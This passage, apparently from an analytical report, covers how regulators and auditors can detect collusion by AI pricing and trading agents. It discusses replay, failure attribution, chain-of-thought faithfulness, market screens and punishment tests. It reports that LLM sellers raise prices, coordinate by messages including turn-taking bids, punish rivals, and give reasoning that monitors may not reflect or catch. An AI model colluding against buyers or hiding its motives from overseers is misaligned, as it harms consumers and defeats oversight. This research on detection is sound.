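Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 61.5 per cent. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent. Making one customer's answer repeatable can also slow other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that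 needed a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 per cent. The paper's method generates text at full speed, checks it against a repeatable calculation, and corrects it if the two differ.

Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast calculations but fill each batch with dummy requests, so that its size stays constant while the model generates text. In one test, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with their method. They guarantee repeatability only on the same hardware and software, so an auditor who replays a decision three years later on newer chips has no such guarantee. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists six schemes of this kind for language models, so the problem looks solvable if slower processing is acceptable.

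A firm has to use one of these schemes when the agent makes the original decision. If it used ordinary software for the decision and repeatable software only for the replay, every replay would give the same answer, but it might not be the one the agent gave. An auditor can check whether the record is genuine by running a repeatable replay with the recorded seed. To estimate how much the headline mattered, the auditor still needs many reruns with different seeds, because each seed gives only one draw from the model's probabilities.

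### Finding the step that caused a failure

Replay becomes harder when several agents share a task. Suppose a data agent copies a balance of £800,000 as £80,000. A portfolio agent reads the low figure and decides to sell most of the client's shares. A checking agent, whose job is to compare orders with the bank's records, approves the sale, and an execution agent carries it out. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" to mean searching for the agent and the step responsible for the failure.

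*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a step as decisive if correcting it and rerunning the later steps would have made the failed task succeed. More than one step can meet this test. Here, correcting any one of the copied balance, the decision to sell or the approval would have prevented the sale. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar test, counting a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements for it makes the task succeed.

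Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake, they attribute the failure to that agent. This rule suits an engineer deciding what to repair, but a court dividing damages between the agents' suppliers might well want the supplier of the agent that made the mistake to pay something too.

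They collected 220 failed tasks from three agent systems that researched questions on the web or repaired software. Experts marked the responsible agent and step in each, and a language model then searched the logs for them:

| Evidence available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace, without the task's correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
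| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because a guess that picks the wrong step by the right agent still counts as correct for the agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. Recording the inputs helped much more than replay did, which supports the earlier advice to turn on the input fields that OpenTelemetry leaves off by default.

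Some of the errors may reflect the difficulty of the question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the experts' first answers scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. None of the tasks involved trading. The third row is the closest to an auditor's position because a trade has no correct answer to compare with. For example, the fund's sale might lose money and still have been sensible.

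Other results come from an older collection of failures called Who&When, which records only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21 per cent of its 184 cases lacked the information needed to assign blame reliably. Shah puts the best accuracy for finding the step that caused the failure at about 14 per cent on this collection. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, reports that a small specialised program beat methods based on language models on the same collection and took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them. *DCFA* (2026) observes that methods relying on a language model's own reasoning get worse as traces grow, and an agent that trades all day produces very long traces.

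Shah proposes rerunning the task from each step in turn, letting the model choose that step again. Every later step also runs again, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. If rerunning from the checking agent's approval prevents the sale 40 per cent of the time, and rerunning only the execution agent never does, the approval was the last chance to stop the sale. Shah has validated this rule only on small artificial examples with known answers.

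An auditor who instead holds the later steps fixed can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the supplier headline prompts the fund's agent to fetch an analyst's forecast, and the agent sells because the forecast is gloomy. If the auditor removes the headline but leaves the forecast in place, the agent still sells and the headline appears irrelevant. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warns that a step may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because it changed a later step.

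Methods that find the right step a third of the time can help an auditor choose where to look first, but they are too unreliable to use for deciding who should pay.

### Comparing stated causes with prices

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, often called a chain of thought, is faithful if it describes what drove the action. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, asked whether unfaithful reasoning goes together with collusion. They tested nine models in the standard simulated market, with the same model running both sellers. Each model completed 6 to 10 runs of 300 rounds.

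Before each round, the agent saw its own last price, its rival's last price and its total profit. The prompt told it to reason step by step and then choose a price. In half the runs, the prompt asked for the highest long-run profit, and in the rest it added that a lower price might attract the rival's customers.

Lee and Park then drew two diagrams of causes for each run. For the first, another language model read the agent's reasoning and listed every causal claim, such as "my rival's price affects my profit". For the second, they used the recorded prices, demand and profits, with statistical tests that include Granger causality, which checks whether one series' past values help to predict another. To treat talkative and terse models alike, they kept only four variables: the seller's price, its rival's price, the seller's demand and its profit. The faithfulness score is

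faithfulness = (3 × overlap + 2 × direction + 1) / 6

Overlap is the number of links that appear in both diagrams divided by the number that appear in either. Direction is the share of the common links that point the same way. GPT-5 scored 0.917 on overlap and 0.935 on direction, which gives 0.937. These were the two-seller results:

| Model | Collusion index | Faithfulness | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
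| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The most collusive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one of the lowest faithfulness scores, but GPT-5 had the highest score and still earned more than the Nash profit. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between collusion and faithfulness, which is not significant (p = 0.43). The averages in their table give about +0.50, which isn't significant either. With only nine models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant by the usual test, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

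The index values are probably too high. Some rounds have an index of 1.16, which would mean that the two sellers earned more than a cartel could, and that is impossible. This is probably because the paper uses a Nash profit of 0.183 and a cartel profit of 0.316, whereas this market's formula gives about 0.223 and 0.337. With the corrected benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's index falls to about 0.79 and GPT-5's to about 0.30, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

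The faithfulness score has weaknesses too. Two diagrams with no link in common still score 0.17. Lee and Park describe a rescaling that would start the scale at 0, but most of their reported figures match the formula without this rescaling. A causal claim counts if the agent makes it in as few as 5 of the 300 rounds. When Lee and Park required 90 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell to 0.50 and GPT-5's to 0.77. Agents also get credit for some links that don't reveal their motives. A seller's price affects its demand because of how the market works, so an agent that mentions this may score well without revealing why it chose the price.

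### Open descriptions of cooperative pricing

An agent's reasoning can be unfaithful, as when it writes that it is responding to demand while its prices follow its rival's. It can also be faithful and describe a harmful plan, such as keeping prices high because a price war would hurt both sellers. Checking whether the reasoning is accurate can catch the first problem but not the second.

Lee and Park classified the agents' reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral, based on its wording. They also classified prices, as competitive if clearly below the rival's last price and cooperative if clearly above it. Their intent divergence measure compares how often each category occurs in the text and in the prices. It is 0 when the proportions are the same and 1 when there is no overlap. The two Claude models had the lowest divergence. According to Lee and Park, when these models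 wrote that they intended to cooperate, they priced cooperatively. None of the open-weight models used any cooperative language.

This measure is rough. If both sellers charge 1.92 in every round, their prices count as neutral, even though 1.92 is the cartel price. The measure also compares totals over 300 rounds, so an agent could write about cooperation in one half of the game and cooperate in the other without raising its divergence.

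Lee and Park's experiment doesn't establish that monitoring a chain of thought "cannot detect collusion", as the paper's subtitle claims. They never asked a person or a program to read the reasoning and decide which sellers were colluding, so they have no detection rate. They also concede that a regulator could identify coordination by the Claude models from the reasoning alone. Their results do show that a low faithfulness score is an unreliable sign of collusion, since GPT-5's high score would make it look safe. They conclude, more modestly, that monitoring reasoning should not be the only safeguard, which is reasonable even though the evidence comes from one simulated market.

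Reasoning is still worth monitoring because it can suggest an explanation that prices alone don't provide. An index of 0.71 could result from several kinds of conduct, whereas "if I stay at 1.92, my rival will too" describes a particular strategy. But an auditor should expect both false alarms and omissions. Tran and Yu found talk of price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's pricing responses and up to 16 per cent of those from open-weight models, yet only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Lee and Park cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models influenced by a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

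Counterfactual replay can also test the reasons an agent does give. If the fund's agent wrote that it sold "to rebalance the portfolio", the drop from 84 to 30 per cent when the headline is removed would show that this reason was at best incomplete. For the seller at 1.92, the auditor could change the rival's last price to 1.66 and rerun the decision 200 times. If the agent still charges 1.92 in nearly every rerun, its price doesn't depend on the rival's last price in the way its reasoning suggests. If it cuts its price, it may be following its stated strategy, or it may just be competing with a cheaper rival.

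## Screening prices, profits and trades for signs of collusion

An auditor needs an agent's records to replay its decisions, but the owner may have deleted them or may refuse to share them. Competition authorities therefore often begin with market data. They compute a screen, a statistic that flags a market or a group of sellers for closer investigation. Screens take little enough work to run on thousands of markets, but none of them proves collusion, because ordinary competition can trigger any of them.

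### Unusually stable prices

Members of a cartel have a reason to leave their prices alone, since the others might take any change for cheating. Prices may therefore vary less once a cartel has formed, even if costs keep moving. To check for this, the auditor divides the standard deviation of a seller's daily prices by their average, both for the suspect period and for an earlier one. Suppose the price averaged 125 cents with a standard deviation of 5 cents (4 per cent) in the earlier period, and 135 cents with a standard deviation of 1.35 cents (1 per cent) in the suspect period. The auditor then needs data on the seller's costs, because steadier costs would probably explain the steadier prices. If costs varied just as much in both periods, the new stability needs another explanation.

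With learning agents, this screen can flag competitive sellers and miss high prices. In the standard simulated market costs never change, so two competitive sellers that have finished learning charge 1.47 in every round and look as stable as a cartel charging 1.92. High prices can also keep changing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired language-model sellers that received different information about the market. One posted a high price and the other learned to stay below it. The first then occasionally returned to the highest permitted price, or briefly cut its price to win customers. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost without ever settling.

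Petrol prices in many countries move in Edgeworth cycles, typically a sharp rise followed by a series of small cuts. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (Holt, Igami and Scheidegger) compares ten methods of finding these cycles automatically. Most worked well on data from two Australian states, but only a few could detect the subtler German cycles. The choice of method could determine whether cycles appeared to be associated with higher or lower markups.

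### Parallel prices and a shared cost

A second screen flags sellers whose prices rise and fall together. The table shows eight weeks of invented prices for two petrol stations, in cents per litre. Without looking at the other's price, each station adds its usual margin to the wholesale cost, give or take a cent for its own reasons.

| Week | Wholesale cost | Price, A | Price, B | Margin, A | Margin, B |
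|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 121 | 126 | 21 | 26 |
| 2 | 100 | 119 | 124 | 19 | 24 |
| 3 | 108 | 129 | 134 | 21 | 26 |
| 4 | 108 | 127 | 132 | 19 | 24 |
| 5 | 112 | 133 | 136 | 21 | 24 |
| 6 | 112 | 131 | 138 | 19 | 26 |
| 7 | 104 | 125 | 128 | 21 | 24 |
| 8 | 104 | 123 | 130 | 19 | 26 |

The correlation between the two prices is 0.95, where 1 means they moved in perfect step. An auditor with only the prices would probably flag these stations. The last two columns show the margins, which are the prices minus the cost. In weeks 1 to 4 the margins are both high or both low, and in weeks 5 to 8 one is high whenever the other is low. The correlation between the margins is zero, so the shared cost explains all of the correlation between the prices.

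Subtraction works here because both stations pass on every cent of a cost change. If they passed on only part of it, the auditor would fit an equation for each station,

price = fixed amount + pass-through × cost + remainder

and then correlate the two remainders. The equation should include any other shared influence the auditor can measure, such as the day of the week or a local holiday. A shared influence that the auditor leaves out, such as a football match that brings both stations more customers, will still look like coordination.

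Controlling for cost can also hide a real cartel. If A and B had agreed to charge exactly 35 cents above wholesale, their margins would never change, so there would be no changes to correlate. The auditor would have to notice that a 35-cent margin is high.

### Margins above a competitive benchmark

An auditor needs a benchmark to judge whether a margin is too high. In the standard simulated market, a price of 1.70 is 70 per cent above cost but only about 16 per cent above the Nash price of 1.47. Even sellers that compete as hard as they can charge 47 per cent more than cost in this market, because their products aren't identical. An auditor who used cost as the benchmark would therefore find excessive margins even where sellers were competing.

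The Nash price depends on how readily buyers switch, so the auditor has to estimate demand. In the formula for buyers' choices, the number 0.25 measures this, and a larger number means more loyal customers. Suppose the true figure is 0.30 and the auditor uses 0.25. Competitive sellers would then charge about 1.55 and earn about 0.246 each, and the auditor would calculate a collusion index of

(0.246 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.20

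for two sellers that aren't colluding at all. To avoid such errors the auditor needs quantities sold as well as prices, and enough past variation in prices to see how customers responded.

### Breaks after sellers adopt an algorithm

The fourth screen compares a market with its own past. If margins jump when sellers start using pricing software, the auditor can treat the jump as a possible sign of collusion without knowing the competitive level, but does need to know that this level didn't change at the same time. Sellers seldom announce when they adopt software, so the auditor may have to infer the date from their behaviour.

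Suppose a station changed its price 4, 6, 4, 6, 10, 12, 10 and 12 times a day in eight successive weeks. To find the likeliest week for a change, the auditor:

1. Fits one average to all eight weeks. The average is 8, and the squared differences from it add up to 80.
2. Splits the series after week 4 and fits two averages, 5 and 11. The squared differences now add up to only 8.
3. Computes the F-statistic, which compares the improvement with the variation that remains: (80 − 8) / (8 / 6) = 54.
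4. Repeats this for every other possible week. A split after week 3 gives an F-statistic of only 12.

The split after week 4 has the highest value, which makes it the best candidate for a break. Some split will rank highest even in a series with no break, so the auditor has to use a stricter threshold than for a date chosen in advance, and should look for other signs of a change around the same time.

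### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), the best-known field study of pricing algorithms, applied this method to minute-by-minute prices for 16,027 German fuel stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The transparency rule described earlier required the stations to report these prices. A trade magazine had reported that pricing software became available to German stations in the summer of 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that bought it.

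The researchers tested each station for breaks in how often it changed its price in a day, the average size of a change, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they identified the week when a break was most likely. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this rule. Some of the matches could be coincidences, because if the three weeks fell at random over three years, two of them would be that close together at about one station in seven. But random dates would be spread evenly over the period, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017, when the software was supposed to have arrived.

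Adopters might also differ from other stations in ways that affect profit, such as having better managers. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise new software for all its stations, and that decision shouldn't depend on any one station's manager.

With this correction, adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9 per cent. The increase depended on competition. Margins didn't change significantly at stations with no rival in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted. If both adopted, the margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre, about 38 per cent, and the price rose by about 4 cents, or about €2 for a 50-litre tank.

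Two of the researchers later summarised a revised version of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe four markers, which replace the size of price changes with responses to oil prices and to the weather:

| | January 2021 draft | Version summarised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average effect on margins | About 9% | About 15% |
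| Effect where every station adopted | 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, puts the last figure at 30 per cent in its announcement of a talk by Ershov. In the published article, Assad and colleagues still find that margins in two- and three-station markets rise only if all the stations adopt. The exact size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but the pattern held when the markers changed.

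The pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because software that predicted demand or wholesale prices more accurately should also help a station without rivals. Margins in the 2021 draft began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which also fits an explanation based on learning. Other explanations remain possible. In Brown and MacKay's model, from *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, automated pricing supports high prices without the usual collusive strategies, because a station gains few customers by cutting its price if a rival's software will instantly match the cut. One version of the model, in which a single fast seller raises everyone's prices, fits the German data poorly, because one adopter in a pair made no difference. The version in which all sellers have fast software fits better.

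The evidence is weakest on adoption, because the researchers never observed whether a station used pricing software or which software it used. The trade magazine had named the Danish company a2i Systems as the provider in Germany, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active there. They also couldn't tell whether two adopters in the same town had bought from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov point out that this matters for policy, since a shared supplier could pass information between rivals, and they recommend that authorities take a census of the software in use. The correction for adoption also fails if a brand introduced other pricing changes together with the software. Shell began matching the lowest price among nearby stations for its loyalty-card holders in 2015, but leaving out Shell stations and their direct competitors didn't change the main results.

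### Sellers in simulated markets

In a simulation, there is no doubt about who uses an algorithm, because the researcher supplies the agents. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put Q-learning agents, which keep the kind of value table described earlier, into the standard market. The agents could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the collusion index averaged about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Prices also stayed high when the sellers' costs or demand differed and when demand was uncertain. The researchers attribute the high prices to the agents punishing price cuts for a limited period.

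A margin screen would catch these sellers easily, but few real markets would give them time to learn. A station that changes its price ten times a day completes 3,650 rounds a year. If the German software learned to avoid competition within a year, it can't have done so by slow trial and error on live prices alone. Clark and Ershov note that suppliers first train their software on historical data, which would shorten the learning. a2i has published little about its method, but what it describes also seems closer to predicting the effects of a price from past data than to experimenting.

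Language-model sellers need far fewer rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran two copies of GPT-4 against each other for 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent read the recent prices and results and its own notes, then chose a price. Prices rose above the competitive level with every wording of the instructions, although the wording affected how far. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result when one seller's product was better than the other's and when demand varied at random.

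How a firm connects the model to the market can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues used a harsher market, where buyers see the products as identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that read the full price history and named one price per round, as in Fish's experiment, still kept prices high. When agents instead read a summary and set the probability of charging each possible price over the next 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the instructions and the model's name would miss this difference.

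### Auctions with and without messages

On an exchange, buyers respond too, and a high asking price may simply go unfilled. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated such a market with five selling agents and five buying agents, all of them language models. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In half of the sessions the sellers could send each other messages. The instructions didn't suggest using them to fix prices. The researchers ran 10 sessions with messages and 10 without, and later added two kinds of pressure to the sessions with messages:

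| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' combined profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| Messages, and a warning that a regulator was reading them | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 (258 to 481) |
| Messages, and a threat from the chief executive to shut down agents with low margins | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 (200 to 593) |

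When sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher and more similar prices, but their average profit was lower because they sold less. A profit of $451 at about $10.50 a lot implies roughly 43 sales out of a possible 150, compared with about 79 without messages. A screen based on profit would therefore have ranked the sellers who could communicate as less suspicious. Asking prices and the number of unfilled orders, both of which an exchange records, would have been more informative.

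The two price intervals overlap, and there are few sessions, so the effect on trade prices is uncertain. The $90 benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. With five sellers at $80 and five buyers at $100, any price between the two would let everyone trade, so a price of $92 isn't by itself evidence of collusion.

Sellers that can talk may also collude without behaving in parallel. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post about auctions with three buyers and three sellers, quotes agents that arranged to take turns at winning. One proposed its own price, asked another seller to stay above it, and added, "We rotate next batch." When sellers take turns, one seller's sales rise as another's fall, so an auditor should also check whether the winners alternate more regularly than would be expected by chance. The quoted messages are clear, but the post's figures for how often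 each model colluded are weak evidence because another language model assigned the scores.

### Trading agents that hold back

Investors who know something about a share's value can also collude, by trading less. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at £10 is worth £13, and each share they buy pushes the price up by 1p. If they compete, each buys 100 shares, the price reaches £12, and each makes £100. If each buys only 75, the price stops at £11.50 and each makes £112.50. Other investors then see a price further from the true value. Each trader is tempted to buy more, since buying 112 shares while the other buys 75 would earn about £127.

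Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning traders would learn to restrain their trading. Yang (2025), discussing their paper in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, describes the setting as a repeated version of Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which informed traders send orders alongside people who trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to their combined orders. The agents earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this.

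In the first, the agents use the price to police each other. A trader that sees the price move further than expected infers that its rival bought too much and responds by trading aggressively. This works when many investors don't react to the information in prices, and when random trading is light enough for each trader to infer from the price what its rival did.

The second mechanism is a bias in how the agents learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose a trader expects £127 from an order for 112 shares and £112.50 from one for 75 shares. It places the larger order, random buying by others pushes the price too high, and it loses £100. If it gives new results a weight of 0.15 and we ignore later rounds, its estimate for the larger order falls to 0.85 × 127 − 0.15 × 100, or about £93. The trader now prefers the smaller order, and if it stops trying the larger one, its low estimate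 remains. A lucky profit doesn't cause the same lasting error, because the trader would repeat the order and correct its estimate. Two agents with the same learning rule can both stop trading aggressively this way without responding to each other.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues blamed the damage to markets on "both artificial intelligence and stupidity". They also reported that the learning bias persisted when prices were highly efficient, while the first mechanism disappeared. A profit screen would flag either kind of market, but the remedies differ. An authority might forbid the strategy that agents use to police each other, whereas an agent with a learning bias needs to experiment more.

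Brown (2025), in the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" when the paper itself says there was no agreement or intent. This is a fair point about ordinary and legal language, and it applies most strongly to the learning bias, but it doesn't affect the finding that profits were too high. Bichler and colleagues saw a similar result in their market for identical goods, where two copies of UCB, a standard learning algorithm, kept prices 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest permitted price, although each learned only from its own profits.

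### When sellers use different agents

Most of these simulations pair identical agents, but real competitors may use different ones. Keppo and colleagues simulated sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model, that differed in their goals, information or technology. They set an agent's patience by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
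|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
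| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between agents in patience and data more than halved the rise in prices. A short-sighted agent has more to gain from undercutting now, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to retaliate. Differences in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Three sellers raised prices further than two, so adding competitors curbed the rise only from the fourth seller onwards.

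Keppo and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, and Q-learning agents that keep learning normally need far more, so the results for these agents may be a poor guide to their long-run behavior. Variety among sellers' models does not always help buyers either. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, sellers earned slightly more with a mixture of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with either model alone, although the intervals overlap widely.

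If variety does weaken collusion, authorities should worry most about markets where every seller has the same software, data and goals. That would fit the German finding that margins rose only when all the stations adopted pricing software, but nobody knows whether those stations used the same product. An auditor can't check for variety from prices and would need the sellers' decision records or their suppliers' customer lists.

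### High profits without collusion

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, argue that high profits alone don't establish collusion. They simulated four power generators that learned how much to charge for their output. They ran 18 versions of the simulation, combining three levels of demand, three cost patterns, and a network with or without limits on how much power each line could carry. Prices were modestly above the generators' costs without line limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high.

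A transmission limit can make a generator indispensable. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts and its only transmission line can bring in 60. A local plant must supply the other 40, so it can charge up to the legal maximum whatever the other generators do. A screen for high profit margins would flag the plant even though it has not coordinated with anyone.

A new criterion for collusion is whether sellers pass up the immediate gain from undercutting to avoid a worse outcome later. The test finds the most profitable bid for one electricity generator while the others' bids stay fixed, then does the same for each generator in turn, cycling through them repeatedly. The result is evidence of collusion if the first generators to deviate gain initially but end up with less profit than they started with.

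The two sellers in the standard pricing market would pass this test at the cartel price. As the earlier example showed, the first seller to cut its price earns more at first, but as the two keep undercutting each other, each seller's profit falls from 0.337 towards 0.223. The indispensable power plant fails the test because it already charges the most profitable price, so it has no gain to pass up.

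Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of the 18 versions for closer study based on markups, price variability, correlations between bids and the gains from deviating. All three had line limits and prices above the competitive benchmark. The two with low demand met the new criterion and showed signs of enforcement. The third, with medium demand, did not meet the criterion, so the researchers attributed its high prices to the structure of the network.

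Even in the two positive cases, the bids didn't consistently fall when the researchers retrained the agents with almost no memory or concern for the future. The network probably also caused some of the high prices in those cases. The researchers judged each test by the shape of the results, without a numerical threshold, so another auditor could read a borderline case differently.

### Which screens can run on exchange data

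Applying the criterion requires every seller's costs and bids. In electricity, the market operator already collects the bids and can model the network, and an authority can estimate a gas plant's costs from the price of gas. In most other markets, the auditor has much less of this information.

| Screen | On an exchange | In an online shop | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable prices | Yes, using the gap between buying and selling quotes | Yes, from collected prices | Shops' costs |
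| Parallel changes | Yes, after controlling for news and the prices of related securities | Only if the auditor collects prices often enough | Shops' shared costs |
| Break after adoption | Yes, where records identify the algorithm | Only by inferring the date | The date of adoption |
| Margins or profits | Partly | Rarely | Costs and demand |
| Gain from undercutting | Rarely | Rarely | Costs, demand and rivals' plans |

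An exchange can run the first two screens today because its order records contain every quote and identify the firm behind it. For example, the exchange could see if three market makers had kept a 4-cent gap between their buying and selling prices for months, even though the share price had become much less volatile and their risk had fallen. To distinguish coordination from a shared reaction, it would compare their quote changes with moves in the index future, which plays the same role here as the wholesale cost does for petrol prices.

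To screen for breaks, an auditor in the EU can look up when the code for a member firm's new algorithm first appeared in a venue's order records. US auditors have no such code, so they would have to infer the date from changes in trading behaviour, as the petrol researchers did.

Profits are harder to screen. An auditor can estimate a market maker's gross earnings by comparing the price of each trade with the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices a minute later. If the firm sold at $20.03 and the midpoint a minute later was $20.01, it made about 2 cents a share. But the records don't include the firm's costs for computers, staff and capital, so the auditor can't tell from them whether 2 cents is more than competition would allow. For traders like those in Dou and colleagues' simulation, the auditor would also need each one's estimate of the share's value when it decided how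 much to buy.

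## Testing whether agents punish a rival that undercuts them

A screen can flag high prices, but it can't show what would happen if one of the sellers cut its price. A cartel survives only if a seller that cuts its price ends up worse off. In the earlier example, a seller that cut from 1.92 to 1.66 gained 0.075 in that round. If the rival then drops to the Nash price for one round and the undercutter does the same, each earns 0.223 instead of 0.337, a loss of 0.114. That loss outweighs the gain unless the undercutter values profit in the next round less than about two-thirds as much as profit in this one.

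Agents enforce high prices by punishing a rival that undercuts them. Without enforcement, high prices would last only until an agent searched for a more profitable price and found one. An auditor can look for enforcement with a forced deviation test, which involves making one agent undercut its rivals in a copy of the market and measuring how they respond.

### Why steady prices hide the response

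Suppose two pairs of sellers charge 1.81 for 100 rounds. In one pair each seller would match a price cut, and in the other neither would react. Since no seller cuts its price, both pairs produce the same prices, sales and profits, and no statistic computed from those records can distinguish the two pairs.

Price changes can look like punishment when they are not. In experiments with GPT-4, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer measured how closely each seller's price followed its rival's previous price, and took a positive link as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu ran the same calculation on sellers that used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, and were instructed to care only about the current round's profit. These sellers had no reason to punish anyone, yet the link was twice as strong as GPT-4's, probably because a seller facing a cheaper rival often earns more by lowering its own price too.

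### The original experiment and its critics

Calvano and colleagues introduced the forced price cut in their 2020 study of Q-learning sellers. After training, they made one seller undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its price in response, and both sellers then raised their prices back to their previous levels. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

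Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment on 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30, and 98 per cent of pairs returned to their earlier prices or cycle of prices. Undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. Economists accept the pattern but disagree about whether it reflects a strategy or is a side effect of how the agents learn.

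Calvano and colleagues argued in 2023 that their sellers' collusion was genuine, because the sellers responded to price cuts and because the result depended on how much weight they gave to future profits. They distinguished this from spurious high prices, which agents can reach merely because their starting estimates of profit were too optimistic. Tran and Yu's results support the second reason. Their Q-learners lowered prices by 1.27 times the size of a rival's cut when they valued future profits, but showed no clear response when they didn't.

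Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Epivent and Lambin found the same price war after a price rise, and their own tests confirmed it. When they forced one seller up to the cartel price, the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so there is no cheating to punish. This isn't decisive evidence against collusion, because in theory a cartel can have a rule that punishes any departure from the agreed price. But no known human cartel has behaved this way, and the finding shows that the agents don't respond this way only to undercutting.

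Den Boer and colleagues pointed out that strategies that are neither stable nor designed to punish can also produce the drop and recovery, so a proper test would have to check every way a seller could deviate. They could do this only for sellers with two possible prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did it for the usual 15 prices by holding one seller's strategy fixed and calculating the other seller's most profitable sequence of prices. That sequence raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and in every pair but one, at least one seller had a profitable deviation. Sellers could therefore still gain from a planned series of price changes, even though the rival's response discouraged a one-round cut.

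Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their runs neither seller could gain by deviating from the prices they settled on, compared with one in 1,024 in the replication. Differences in training may explain part of this large gap, since the replication stopped after two million rounds and restarted the market every 10,000, whereas the original continued until behaviour had been stable for 100,000 rounds. The replication's check under the original rules covered only five pairs.

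Its other results are harder to explain as learned punishment. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of starting prices led back to the same outcome, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, with learning switched off, a price-based index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so the high prices depended on pairing sellers that had trained together.

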